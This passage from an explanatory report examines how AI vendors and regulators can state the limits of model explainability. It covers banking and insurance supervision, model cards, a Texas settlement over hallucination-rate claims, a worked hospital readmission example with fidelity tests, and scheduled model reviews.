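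They would first make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs across a variety of scenarios. Supervisors could then allow some models that fall short of the explainability standard, but only if the shortfall is limited, given how risky the use is, and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones.

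The bank would also have to make up for the missing explanation. It could frequently test whether the model gives consistent results, sometimes using outside testers, and monitor its outputs. It could assign more people to check decisions and control its data more carefully. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme situations. If a failure could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

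Models used in setting how much capital a bank must hold are a harder case, because a mistake could leave the bank without enough money to absorb its losses. One compromise would be to allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk. Another is a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement, and so limits the damage from a mistake that nobody can see inside the model. If the standard method requires £100 million and the floor is 80 per cent, the bank must hold at least £80 million, even if its own model produces a figure of £50 million.

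Insurance supervisors have similar options. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. An insurer that can't explain a highly complex model as well as it would like should consider extra safeguards, such as human oversight, and document them.

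This is the most detailed official version of the case for stated limits, but it leaves supervisors to decide how large an explainability gap is too large, which CDBF notes is unclear. The decision is harder because, without a ground truth, supervisors have no agreed way to measure the gap. The proposal also matters only where complex models perform better than simpler ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have questioned whether they always do.

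### Writing down the trade-off

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Beyond Explainability*, Burt, Shirrell and colleagues (2018) advised organisations that had to choose between accuracy and explainability to "document this trade off from the start". They accepted that a more accurate model might be harder to explain, but they wanted any loss of explainability to be a conscious decision. The Future of Privacy Forum (2018), a non-profit, published the guide with Immuta, which sells data management software and could expect to gain if more organisations kept careful records of their models.

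At a minimum, Burt and colleagues wanted a record of how and why the organisation chose a model, with supporting data and both a legal and a technical analysis. They also wanted it to describe any known or potential limitations of the techniques. Their checklist includes questions about which other models the developers considered, and whether and how they traded accuracy against explainability.

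Such a record would help the hospital even if Rudin is right that the trade-off is often a myth. The vendor would have to report the network's accuracy alongside that of the best points table it had tried. If the two were equally accurate, the hospital would have no reason to buy the network. If the vendor had never tried a points table, the hospital would learn that too.

The guide also has one group build the model and document its aims and assumptions, while a second group of data scientists reviews that work with lawyers. Further reviews follow at least every six months. The documentation must explain how to take the model out of use and what would replace it. Burt and colleagues wanted the effort to match the stakes, so a model that recommends films could carry more unknown risks than one that affects patients. They also wrote that nobody can certify a model as free from risk.

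Burt and colleagues hoped that models would become easier to explain, but they didn't expect the problem to disappear. They thought the promise of machine learning was directly connected to the fact that nobody can fully explain the models in terms people understand.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives a related reason to document how people build a model. Developers often value machine learning because it finds patterns that defy intuition, so a person who reads a model's rule may still be unable to judge whether it is justified. A doctor could see that the pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. To decide whether to trust that, she also needed to know how the developers had collected their data and what they had left out, which an explanation of the model alone wouldn't have told her.

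### An accuracy claim in Texas

Documenting limits makes little difference if vendors can write whatever they like. A Texas case shows that a regulator can act on a specific claim, although that claim was about accuracy rather than explainability.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading content that the software produces. In a September 2024 press release, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company and said an investigation had found that the figures were "likely inaccurate"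 and might have deceived hospitals.

The two rates are the same number written differently. A hospital can't interpret either without knowing what counts as a severe error and whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or separate facts. Even with clear definitions, the claim would be very hard to check. If the rate refers to summaries, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. A more modest claim can be tested with a much smaller sample. If a vendor states that its explanations pass a named fidelity test for 85 per cent of patients, a hospital could estimate the true figure to within about four percentage points from a random sample of 400.

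WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes what Pieces agreed to do. For five years, whenever it advertises a measurement of its generative AI's outputs, it must either define the measurement and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also document the types of data or models used in training and explain the product's intended purpose. It must disclose limitations that it knows about or could reasonably discover, including risks to patients, and warn users about misuses that make errors more likely. Much of this information could be included in a model card.

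The direct cost to Pieces was fairly small. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the agreement imposed none. Pieces still faced an investigation, bad publicity and years of obligations. It denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the rate was the "sole focus" of the agreement, and that the attorney general could rescind the agreement after a year.

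Other companies may face larger costs. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI under its deceptive trade practices laws, alleging that the company markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail to protect users. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

Neither case shows how a regulator would treat a false promise to explain every output. The Pieces agreement also bars the company from misleading customers about its products' functionality or other features, and similar wording might well cover such a promise. But Pieces was easier to challenge because it had published a number. With a promise to explain, the regulator would first have to establish what the vendor meant by "explain", because the vendor could point to a list of feature attributions and insist that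 it had kept its word.

A vendor that publishes precise limits risks much more than one that only calls its product "explainable," because regulators and customers can test those limits. Many vendors will therefore prefer the vague promise unless customers or regulators insist on precise limits.

### Comparing models with people

Another argument for accepting limits is that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. In July 2025 Debevoise argued that the demand for explainable AI assumes we know how people decide. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy or her doubts about an applicant's side business affected a refusal. Lawyers on a hiring committee may give different reasons for making the same offer. They can still report what information they considered, who made the decision and what impressed them most, but nobody expects them to calculate how much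 the candidate's knowledge of Arabic counted.

Debevoise then imagines software that scores CVs from 1 to 10 and names the two factors that mattered most, without giving their exact weights. It asks whether this is really any different from what we could reasonably expect of a person. Its low opinion of human explanations has some support. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) quotes a draft of the NIST report, which called people's explanations of their own judgments "largely unreliable".

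But Debevoise's example assumes that the software can correctly name the two factors, which is the hard part. A points table could do this. A language model would produce two factors on request, but Debevoise itself thinks a language model's account of its own reasons is almost certainly inaccurate. Newer models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This looks more convincing, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these steps don't necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion either.

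Another objection to the comparison itself is that we can question people and hold them responsible. A manager can show the loan officer two similar applications that she decided differently and ask why. If the answers are bad enough, the manager can retrain or dismiss her, and knowing this may make her more careful. Babic and Cohen add that we usually need to know someone's actual reasons before we can blame or praise them. An officer who refused a loan out of prejudice deserves more blame than one who misread a payslip, and we can't use a reason made up afterwards to tell which of them we are dealing with.

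Software is in some ways easier to test than a person. A loan officer can only guess whether she would have approved a woman's application if it had come from a man. With software, a bank can change the applicant's sex on a thousand applications and count how many decisions change. If the software is a language model, the bank may have to repeat the test, because the model can give different answers to the same input.

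Responsibility is a bigger problem, because punishing a network achieves nothing. A regulator has to hold the vendor and the bank responsible, so it needs to know what they knew when they chose the model. Records like those Burt and colleagues recommend would help, since they name the people who tested the model and describe what the organisation did about the results. The comparison with people therefore supports documentation only if it identifies who made the decisions.

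We can also reasonably ask more of a model than of a loan officer. Her prejudices affect the people whose applications she handles, while a fault in a popular model can affect customers at every bank that buys it. Debevoise shows that full explainability is more than we demand of people, but what we accept from one person may not be enough for a system that makes decisions about millions.

### Whether stating limits excuses developers

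A vendor that can satisfy its customers by writing "we cannot explain these scores" in a model card may stop trying to explain them. This objection is serious because writing that sentence costs almost nothing compared with research on explanations.

Promising full explainability doesn't give a vendor much reason to improve its explanations. A vendor that already claims to explain everything can't advertise an improvement without admitting that the earlier claim was false. One that has published a figure of 70 per cent can later advertise 80. If its document also sets a date for the next review, customers can ask why the figure hasn't changed and whether a competitor has done better.

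The proposals from Burt and from Pérez-Cruz and their colleagues also require more than admitting that a model can't be fully explained. Under the first, developers must record why they gave up some explainability and which alternatives they considered. Under the second, a bank must show that the complex model is clearly better and pay for extra testing and supervision. If those costs are high enough, the bank has a financial reason to prefer a model it can explain.

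Still, a vendor could describe its limits honestly, improve nothing for ten years and keep every commitment it had made. The buyer or regulator therefore has to set a minimum before seeing what the vendor offers. The hospital could require reasons that pass a named fidelity test for at least nine in ten patients, and refuse to use the network for any group of patients for whom the explanations fall below that level. If the explanations failed for surgical patients, the nurses would keep using the points table for those patients, and the vendor would have to improve its explanations to win that part of the contract.

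## How model cards are written and how they state the limits of explanation

The hospital can hold its vendor to providing reasons that work for nine in ten patients only if the vendor publishes how often they work for each group of patients and describes the test used. A model card is the obvious place for this information, but the original model card design includes very little about explanation.

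Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because researchers kept discovering that commercial models worked badly for some groups of people, usually after companies had put the models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems couldn't detect her face, and she and her collaborators went on to show that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could have known this beforehand if the developers had tested for it and published the results. The paper therefore proposes that developers release each model with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it works for different people.

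### The nine sections of a card

A card starts with the model details, which include the developer's name, the date, the version and the type of model. A hospital that hears about a fault needs the version to check whether its own model is affected, and the developer's name may point to a conflict of interest. Mitchell and colleagues didn't expect companies to reveal trade secrets in this section.

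The section on intended use covers what the developer built the model to do, who should use it and which uses to avoid. The idea of listing uses to avoid came from warning labels on food and toys. A good entry for the hospital's network might be "for ranking adult patients for follow-up calls, not for deciding whether a patient is well enough to go home". Without the second half, a manager might treat a low score as permission to discharge someone early.

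Factors are things that could change how well the model works, including the groups people belong to, the instruments that supply the data and the conditions of use. A face detector may do worse in poor light or with a different camera, and the hospital's network may do worse for patients who have just moved to the area, because their records are short. Developers should list the factors they can foresee and the factors they tested, and explain any difference. In a sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues named race and skin type as potentially relevant but tested only age and gender, because no public set of smile photographs had labels for the rest.

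In the metrics section, developers explain which measures of success they chose and why. The people who use a model and the people it is used on can want different measures. Someone scanning a crowd for a suspect wants the fewest missed matches, while the people in the crowd want the fewest false ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting every type of error and explaining which the developers tried hardest to avoid. Developers should also give the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. If the hospital lowered its cut-off from 30 to 20 per cent, the network would catch more of the patients who come back, but the nurses would have more calls to make.

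Two sections describe the test data and the training data. The test data should include public datasets, so that other people can repeat the test, and some cases that the developers expect to be hard. Developers can write less about training data that is confidential, but they should at least state what share of it comes from each group of people. If the hospital learned that only 2 per cent of the vendor's training records came from patients over 85, for example, it would know to check the scores of its oldest patients first.

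The test results come next, followed by ethical considerations and caveats. Under ethical considerations, developers describe the harm the model could do and what they did about it. If they considered a risk but couldn't work out how likely it was, they should say so. The caveats cover whatever remains, such as groups missing from the test data. In the smile detector's card, the caveats include the lack of data on race or skin type.

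### Why an average isn't enough

Suppose the vendor tests its network on 400 past patients who came back within 30 days, with 100 in each of four groups. The network had flagged 90 of the younger men, 70 of the older men, 70 of the younger women and 90 of the older women. It therefore caught 80 per cent of the patients of each sex and 80 per cent of those in each age group. A card that reported results by sex and by age, but not by both together, would show no differences, although the network missed three times as many older men as older women.

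Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report results for combinations of characteristics as well as for each one alone. They borrow the idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. Emma DeGraffenreid and others claimed that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges pointed out that General Motors hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men, so separate hiring figures for women and Black people didn't show what happened to Black women.

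When the smile detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of men's real smiles than of women's. A single accuracy figure would not have supported Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion that the detector suited tasks such as finding fun moments in a photo collection better than tasks where it matters that someone isn't smiling.

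Each figure becomes less certain as developers divide the results into smaller groups. If a group includes only ten readmitted patients and the network identifies nine of them, its true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want each figure to come with a confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the test results.

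Results can also change a great deal between versions of a model. The other sample card covers Perspective, a tool that scores online comments for how toxic readers would find them. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth scored them much more evenly, so either version's card would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge the other.

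A developer can still choose flattering tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended other checks, including third-party audits. Saliency maps and similar explanation methods appear only among the optional details, so a developer can complete all nine sections without mentioning whether anyone can explain the model's outputs.

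### Datasheets, FactSheets and system cards

Datasheets and the similar data cards cover what a dataset contains, how people collected and processed it, and why they are using it, according to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024). The hospital might consult one to check whether "emergency visits" includes visits to other hospitals. Mitchell and colleagues would keep a summary of the data in the model card and leave the detail to a datasheet, whereas *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposes moving all the information about the data to a separate card.

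IBM's FactSheets cover an AI service, which may combine several models. IBM based them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets certain standards. Compared with a datasheet, which is mainly a description, a FactSheet is therefore closer to a statement that a customer can hold the supplier to.

A system card covers a whole deployed product, including the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's card for *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, for example, describes software that checks the user's request before image generation begins, any picture the user supplies, and the finished image before the user sees it. A card for the image model alone would omit these checks. The same applies to the hospital, where what a nurse learns about a score depends on both the network and the screen that displays the score.

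The intended readership has narrowed since 2018. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to understand the model and pursue remedies. Google's *Model Cards* now describes the cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences", though the company thinks regulators and end users can learn something from them. The woman of 78 is unlikely to read one, so if the hospital wants patients to know the limits of its explanations, someone will have to write a separate version for them.

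*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, proposes that any of these documents should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust (CLeAR). Mitchell and one of the researchers behind FactSheets helped write it. Two vendors' cards are comparable if they follow the same format. A legible card is one its intended readers can understand, and the framework explicitly asks developers to admit gaps in their knowledge and areas that need improvement. An actionable card has enough detail for its readers to base a decision on it. A robust card stays up to date, which takes money and staff.

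Chmielinski and colleagues accept that these aims conflict. The more closely every card follows one format, the less room it has for details that matter to a particular model. A card for software that looks for cancer in scans should probably lead with the share of cancers the software misses, while overall accuracy may be the best measure for a spam filter. Details that a data scientist needs may also make a card too hard for a nurse to follow. Writers can put a short summary before the technical material or write separate versions for different readers.

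They want documentation to be mandatory whenever someone creates, uses or sells an AI system, but would let companies redact trade secrets. That exception shouldn't let a vendor withhold a fidelity result. A statement that explanations matched the network for 91 per cent of patients would give a competitor almost no help in copying it.

### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a model card alongside a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms can already recognise known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier for images that nobody has reported. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for a classifier of this kind.

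ROOST isn't a neutral judge, because it makes a free moderation tool called Coop and worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to it. Camille François of ROOST also co-wrote the most detailed outside assessment, as did Mitchell, the lead author of the original model card proposal. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) is enthusiastic about the card but also draws attention to its worst figures.

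The classifier correctly flagged about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. It missed images of Black victims 2.5 to 4 times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that this would leave Black children less protected if the test images resemble real ones. They expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and show an improvement. They also can't tell whether rival classifiers do any better, because their makers don't publish cards.

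Rodriguez and colleagues argue that such figures help an organisation decide where to set its cut-off and when to bring in human reviewers. A platform that found the 61.3 per cent unacceptable could lower the cut-off and employ more people to handle the extra false alarms. OpenAI can also use the figures to identify a specific fault to work on, and research funders can use them to see where progress is most needed.

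ROOST notes that the card also contains weaker results for images of the youngest children and a warning that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. According to another entry, precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, can differ greatly between a test and a live platform, partly because abuse images are much rarer on most platforms than in a test set. An imaginary classifier might catch 90 per cent of abuse images and wrongly flag one innocent image in 1,000. If half the images in a test show abuse, nearly every flag will be correct. But on a platform where one upload in 10,000 shows abuse, the same classifier will flag about 90 abuse images and 1,000 innocent ones in every million uploads. A platform that relied on the test alone to decide how many reviewers to hire would hire far too few.

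OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the company's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images while finding roughly as many that showed abuse. If the old tool flagged 10,000 images a week and 1,000 of them showed abuse, reviewers would look at only 5,200 and still find about 1,000, which would save them time and some distress.

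Results from the companies that tested the classifier early are harder to use. At one, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, so readers can't use them to compare how well the classifier worked at the two companies. Comparable documentation would solve this problem, and OpenAI itself calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

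The training data matters to a buyer too. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* distinguishes classifiers that learned from real abuse material from those that combine a nudity detector with a tool for estimating age. The combined kind avoids training on images that are usually illegal to possess, but it misses some abuse that the other kind can detect. OpenAI trained its classifier on data from past cases with help from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A buyer who knows this can expect OpenAI's classifier to make different mistakes from a combined tool, even if both have the same overall accuracy.

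OpenAI (2026) divides the card into sections on architecture, data, training, evaluation, intended uses and known limitations, among others, but none is devoted to explaining why the classifier flagged a particular image. This matters less than it would at the hospital, because organisations that use the classifier must have a way to review what it flags, and a trained reviewer can usually see whether an image shows abuse. A nurse can't tell by looking at the 78-year-old woman whether she will return within 30 days. Because the nurse can't check the score directly, she depends much more on the reasons given with it, and the card needs to state how far she can trust them.

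### What official guidance asks for

Phillips and colleagues set out four principles of explainable AI in their NIST report. A system should supply explanations, its intended users should be able to understand them, and they should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should identify cases it wasn't built for and cases where its answer isn't reliable. For example, bird-identification software shown a picture of an apple should report that it can't find a bird instead of naming the nearest species. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles when it commented on a draft.

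Knowledge limits in this sense concern the system's answers. An accurate score can come with a false explanation, so the vendor needs to apply the principle to explanations separately. A model card alone does not satisfy the principle. The vendor can use the card to warn nurses that some explanations will be wrong, but only the software can flag a wrong explanation when it appears on the screen.

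NIST published the final report in September 2021. It proposed the principles only for systems that are meant or required to be explainable, and they are not legally binding. The EU's AI Act is a law, and its Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisations that use it instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Annex IV lists the contents of a longer technical file for the authorities, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, dated and signed test reports, the limits of the system's performance, and measures that help users interpret its output.

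Much of this matches a good model card, and *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* tried to match the two in detail. But it used a draft of the Act, so its references to particular articles and annexes may not fit the final law. The dates have also been in doubt since the European Commission proposed delaying them, until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A vendor should check which date applies to its product before telling a hospital that Article 13 is in force.

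The official guidance that comes closest to a stated limit of explanation is *Documentation*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. *Documentation* suggests that organisations record whether they could have used a more interpretable model and, if not, why not. If they use a black box, they should document how their explanation tools provide enough detail for their field. They should also record how staff will see "indicators of the limitations and uncertainty levels of these tools". The effort they put into this documentation should match the risk.

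The ICO offers these as suggestions that may not apply to every organisation. The guidance's summary of the law on automated decisions predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed that law, so a British hospital should check it against the new Act before relying on it. The advice on black boxes is still useful.

None of these texts specifies a fidelity test, so a vendor could largely meet their requirements with a few general statements about limitations that no customer could check.

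### An entry for the hospital

A useful entry must list for the hospital the outputs the vendor can explain, the method of explanation and whom it is for. It must also include a fidelity test with its result, and a stability test, which checks whether the explanation stays the same when nothing about the patient has changed. It should also list what remains unexplained and include instructions for staff in those cases.

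The hospital's vendor might write the entry below, in which all the figures are invented. The method is a local surrogate like LIME.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outputs covered | Whether version 2.3 of the network rates an adult inpatient as high risk (a 30 per cent or greater chance of readmission within 30 days) or not |
| Method | A local surrogate. The software scores 500 randomly altered copies of the patient's record, fits a simple formula to the results and lists the three factors with the most weight |
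| Fidelity | We tested 10,000 past admissions that we had not used to build the network. The surrogate and the network gave the same rating in 9,100. In the other 900, the reason given describes a result the network did not produce. They agreed for 6,650 of 7,000 medical patients and 2,450 of 3,000 surgical patients |
| Stability | We ran the method again on the same 10,000 records. The top factor changed in 1,600 |
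| Intended reader | Nurses and doctors who arrange follow-up care. A named member of staff answers questions from patients |
| Not explained | How the factors combine, and whether any of them causes readmissions. Matching ratings do not prove that the network used the listed factors |
| What to do | When the two ratings differ, or the top factor changes on a second run, the screen shows "no reliable explanation". Use the points table for these patients and for all surgical patients |

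Suppose the 78-year-old woman is one of the 900 cases. The network gives her a 34 per cent chance of readmission, which makes her high risk, but the surrogate's formula gives her 22 per cent, which doesn't. The screen would list heart failure, emergency visits and length of stay as the reasons for her high rating. A nurse who saw only that list couldn't know that those factors lead to the opposite rating in the surrogate's formula.

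The software can detect this, though, because it calculates both ratings for every new patient. Rudin objects that nobody knows in advance which explanations are wrong. For this kind of error, the vendor can answer that objection by comparing the two ratings and withholding the explanation when they differ. The vendor commits to doing so in the last row of the entry.

Comparing ratings can't show whether the surrogate reached the same rating as the network for a different reason. The vendor could check for this by changing the surrogate's top factor in each record and running the network again. If the top factor is heart failure but the network's score hardly changes without it, the stated reason is probably wrong. This test is also imperfect, since a record with heart failure removed may still list the drugs that treat it, and few real patients have records like that. But it would show whether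 the listed factors affect the network's score.

Explanations can change between runs because the method alters the copies at random. A second run uses different copies and may produce a different formula. In 16 per cent of cases, the change was large enough to put another factor at the top. A nurse who reopened the woman's record might find emergency visits listed as the main factor instead of heart failure. Scoring more copies would probably reduce this instability, but the explanation would take longer to appear.

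The hospital can't add the 900 and the 1,600 together, because some explanations may fail both tests. The number with a known fault is between 1,600, if all 900 are also among the 1,600, and 2,500, if none are. Between 7,500 and 8,400 of the 10,000 explanations therefore pass both tests. The vendor has the data to give the exact number, and the hospital should ask for it, because it determines how often nurses will see a blank where they expected a reason.

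The breakdown by type of patient matters more to the hospital than the overall figure of 91 per cent. Agreement is 95 per cent for medical patients but only about 82 per cent for surgical patients, below the hospital's minimum of 90 per cent. The test included 3,000 surgical patients, so chance could plausibly account for only one or two percentage points of the shortfall. Someone who saw only the overall figure would have concluded that the explanations were good enough for everyone.

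The vendor should also report agreement separately for patients the network rates as high risk and for the rest, which even this entry does not do. Suppose the network rated 1,500 of the 10,000 patients as high risk. A useless surrogate that rated no one as high risk would still agree with it on 85 per cent of all patients, so 91 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Nurses will mostly read explanations for the high-risk patients. If half of the 900 disagreements fell among those 1,500, the surrogate would disagree with the network on 30 per cent of them.

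The field for the intended reader affects what the vendor should test. Phillips and colleagues point out that a neuroscientist describes a new finding differently to a colleague than to an undergraduate. Similarly, three factors may be enough for a nurse deciding whom to call first, but they wouldn't be enough for a data scientist investigating why the surrogate does so badly on surgical patients.

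By contrast, the hospital learns nothing about its model from a card that contains only the sentence "the model's outputs may be hard to interpret", because that is true of practically every neural network. A nurse can't tell whether the warning applies to one patient in a hundred or to most of them, or what to do differently. "Explanations are approximate and should be used alongside clinical judgement" has the same faults, though it sounds more responsible.

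The hospital can prevent this by putting the seven fields into its own purchasing form. A vendor that has never tested its explanations would have to leave the fidelity field blank, and the hospital could ask why. ROOST does something similar in Coop, which includes space for a model card for each outside classifier and leaves the fields empty when the developer has supplied nothing.

The vague sentence is also convenient for a vendor, who can copy it from one version's card to the next because no change to the network could make it false. The figure of 9,100 applies only to version 2.3 and the patients in that test. If the vendor retrains the network or the hospital starts admitting a different mix of patients, someone has to run the test again.

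## Scheduled reviews of models and their documentation

The figures in the vendor's entry were correct on the day of the test, but how long they stay correct depends as much on the hospital as on the vendor.

### Why a stated limit expires

Suppose the hospital opens a hip-replacement unit, and surgical patients rise from 30 to 50 per cent of its admissions. The network hasn't changed, and the surrogate still agrees with it for 95 per cent of medical patients and about 82 per cent of surgical ones. But overall agreement falls from 91 per cent to about 88, so the main figure on the card is wrong. Statisticians call it data shift when the cases a model handles no longer resemble the ones its developer tested.

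Some shifts are harder to notice. If clerks start recording urgent-care visits as emergency visits, the input keeps its name but changes its meaning, as length of stay did in the Toronto version of LACE. If a new heart-failure clinic kept more patients well at home, the network would overestimate their risk, even though every entry in their records was correct.

The card can also go out of date when the vendor updates the network or when the explanation software changes. Version 2.4 of the network, for example, might predict readmissions better but be harder for the surrogate to imitate. If the network runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital may not know about an update unless the contract requires the vendor to announce it.

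New uses are the easiest to overlook because neither the software nor the patients have to change. If a manager ignores the card and uses the scores to decide who can go home, a mistake could kill a patient, where before it would have wasted a few minutes of a nurse's time. An explanation that is wrong for one medical patient in twenty may then no longer be good enough.

### Dates and events

A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. It suits gradual changes, such as an ageing population, and faults that nobody has reported. An event review takes place when something specified in advance happens, such as the release of a new version. It catches sudden changes that might otherwise go unreviewed for months, but only if someone notices the event and admits that it counts, and a vendor might call a retrained network a minor fix.

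The hospital needs both kinds. For each one it should record who does the review, what threshold they apply and what happens if the model fails. It could add these checkpoints to its contract:

| When | Who reviews | Threshold | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | The hospital's data team | The surrogate and the network agree for at least 90 per cent of medical patients | Nurses use the points table for medical patients until the vendor passes a new test |
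| Every year | A statistician with no ties to the vendor | For the same number of calls, the network finds more returning patients than the points table | The hospital stops using the network |
| Before any update to the network or the explanation software | The vendor runs the tests and the data team repeats them | Fidelity and stability are no worse than on the current card, for each group of patients | The hospital keeps the old version |
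| Before any new use | The hospital's head of patient safety | The vendor has tested the network for that use | The hospital forbids the use |

The intervals differ because the reviewers need different amounts of data. Suppose the hospital discharges 200 medical and 100 surgical patients a month. The software calculates both ratings for every patient straight away, so after three months the data team has 600 medical patients to check. If the card is still right, the ratings should agree for about 570 of them, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 10. A result below 540 (90 per cent) would mean something had changed.

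It takes longer to find out whether the network still predicts well. If 12 per cent of patients are readmitted, the hospital has only 108 readmissions in three months. A network that catches 80 per cent of them could easily appear to catch 73 or 87 per cent. With a year's 432 readmissions, the uncertainty falls to about four percentage points either way.

The follow-up calls complicate the yearly review. If the calls work, some patients the network flagged will stay well because a nurse phoned them, and those flags will seem like false alarms. The statistician might examine flagged patients whom nobody could reach, although people who don't answer the phone may differ from those who do.

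The hospital also has to set its thresholds before it sees the results, because a manager who has already paid for the network and trained the nurses will be tempted to accept 88 per cent as close enough.

### US banks lose the yearly date

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told American banks to review every model at least once a year, and more often if necessary. Their guidance, known as SR 11-7, remained in use for 15 years. Each review was meant to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the bank had validated it sufficiently. A review could confirm the earlier validation or call for more work. Banks also had to validate material changes to their models.

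On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. It sets no yearly minimum for reviews. The timing and frequency of validation now depend on factors such as the model's purpose, how often and how much it changes, and the limits of the data.

Much of the advice on responding to particular events remains. Banks should monitor whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. If a model's results repeatedly fall outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. A bank that wants to use a model for something new should consider analyzing that use and its limitations further. If it urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should inform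 the relevant people of the model's limitations and decide on controls, such as restricting its use.

The new text also partly addresses a warning Pérez-Cruz and colleagues gave seven months earlier that strict guidelines could rule out models nobody can fully explain. The Federal Reserve now accepts that examining a model's theory may be impractical in some cases, and that a bank might instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

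A good argument for dropping the yearly minimum is that a bank may have hundreds of models, and a yearly review of one that forecasts demand for stationery leaves less time to review one that approves mortgages. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate their models every year, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin it issued with the new guidance.

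Under SR 26-2, a review has a firm date only if the bank sets one in its own policy, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They may still act if poor management of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. Such problems usually become clear only after something has gone wrong, whereas an examiner could notice a missed yearly review beforehand.

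SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide for themselves how to control these systems. This seems backwards for stated limits, since a fast-changing model needs a review date more than a stable one does. The OCC wrote in April that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of such systems, so they may still issue separate guidance.

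### Medical devices that change according to a plan

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its software every few months would have to keep applying or keep selling an old model. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

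A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, including the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will manage the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the protocol. If a new version fails the tests, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. Users must also get updated information about the device.

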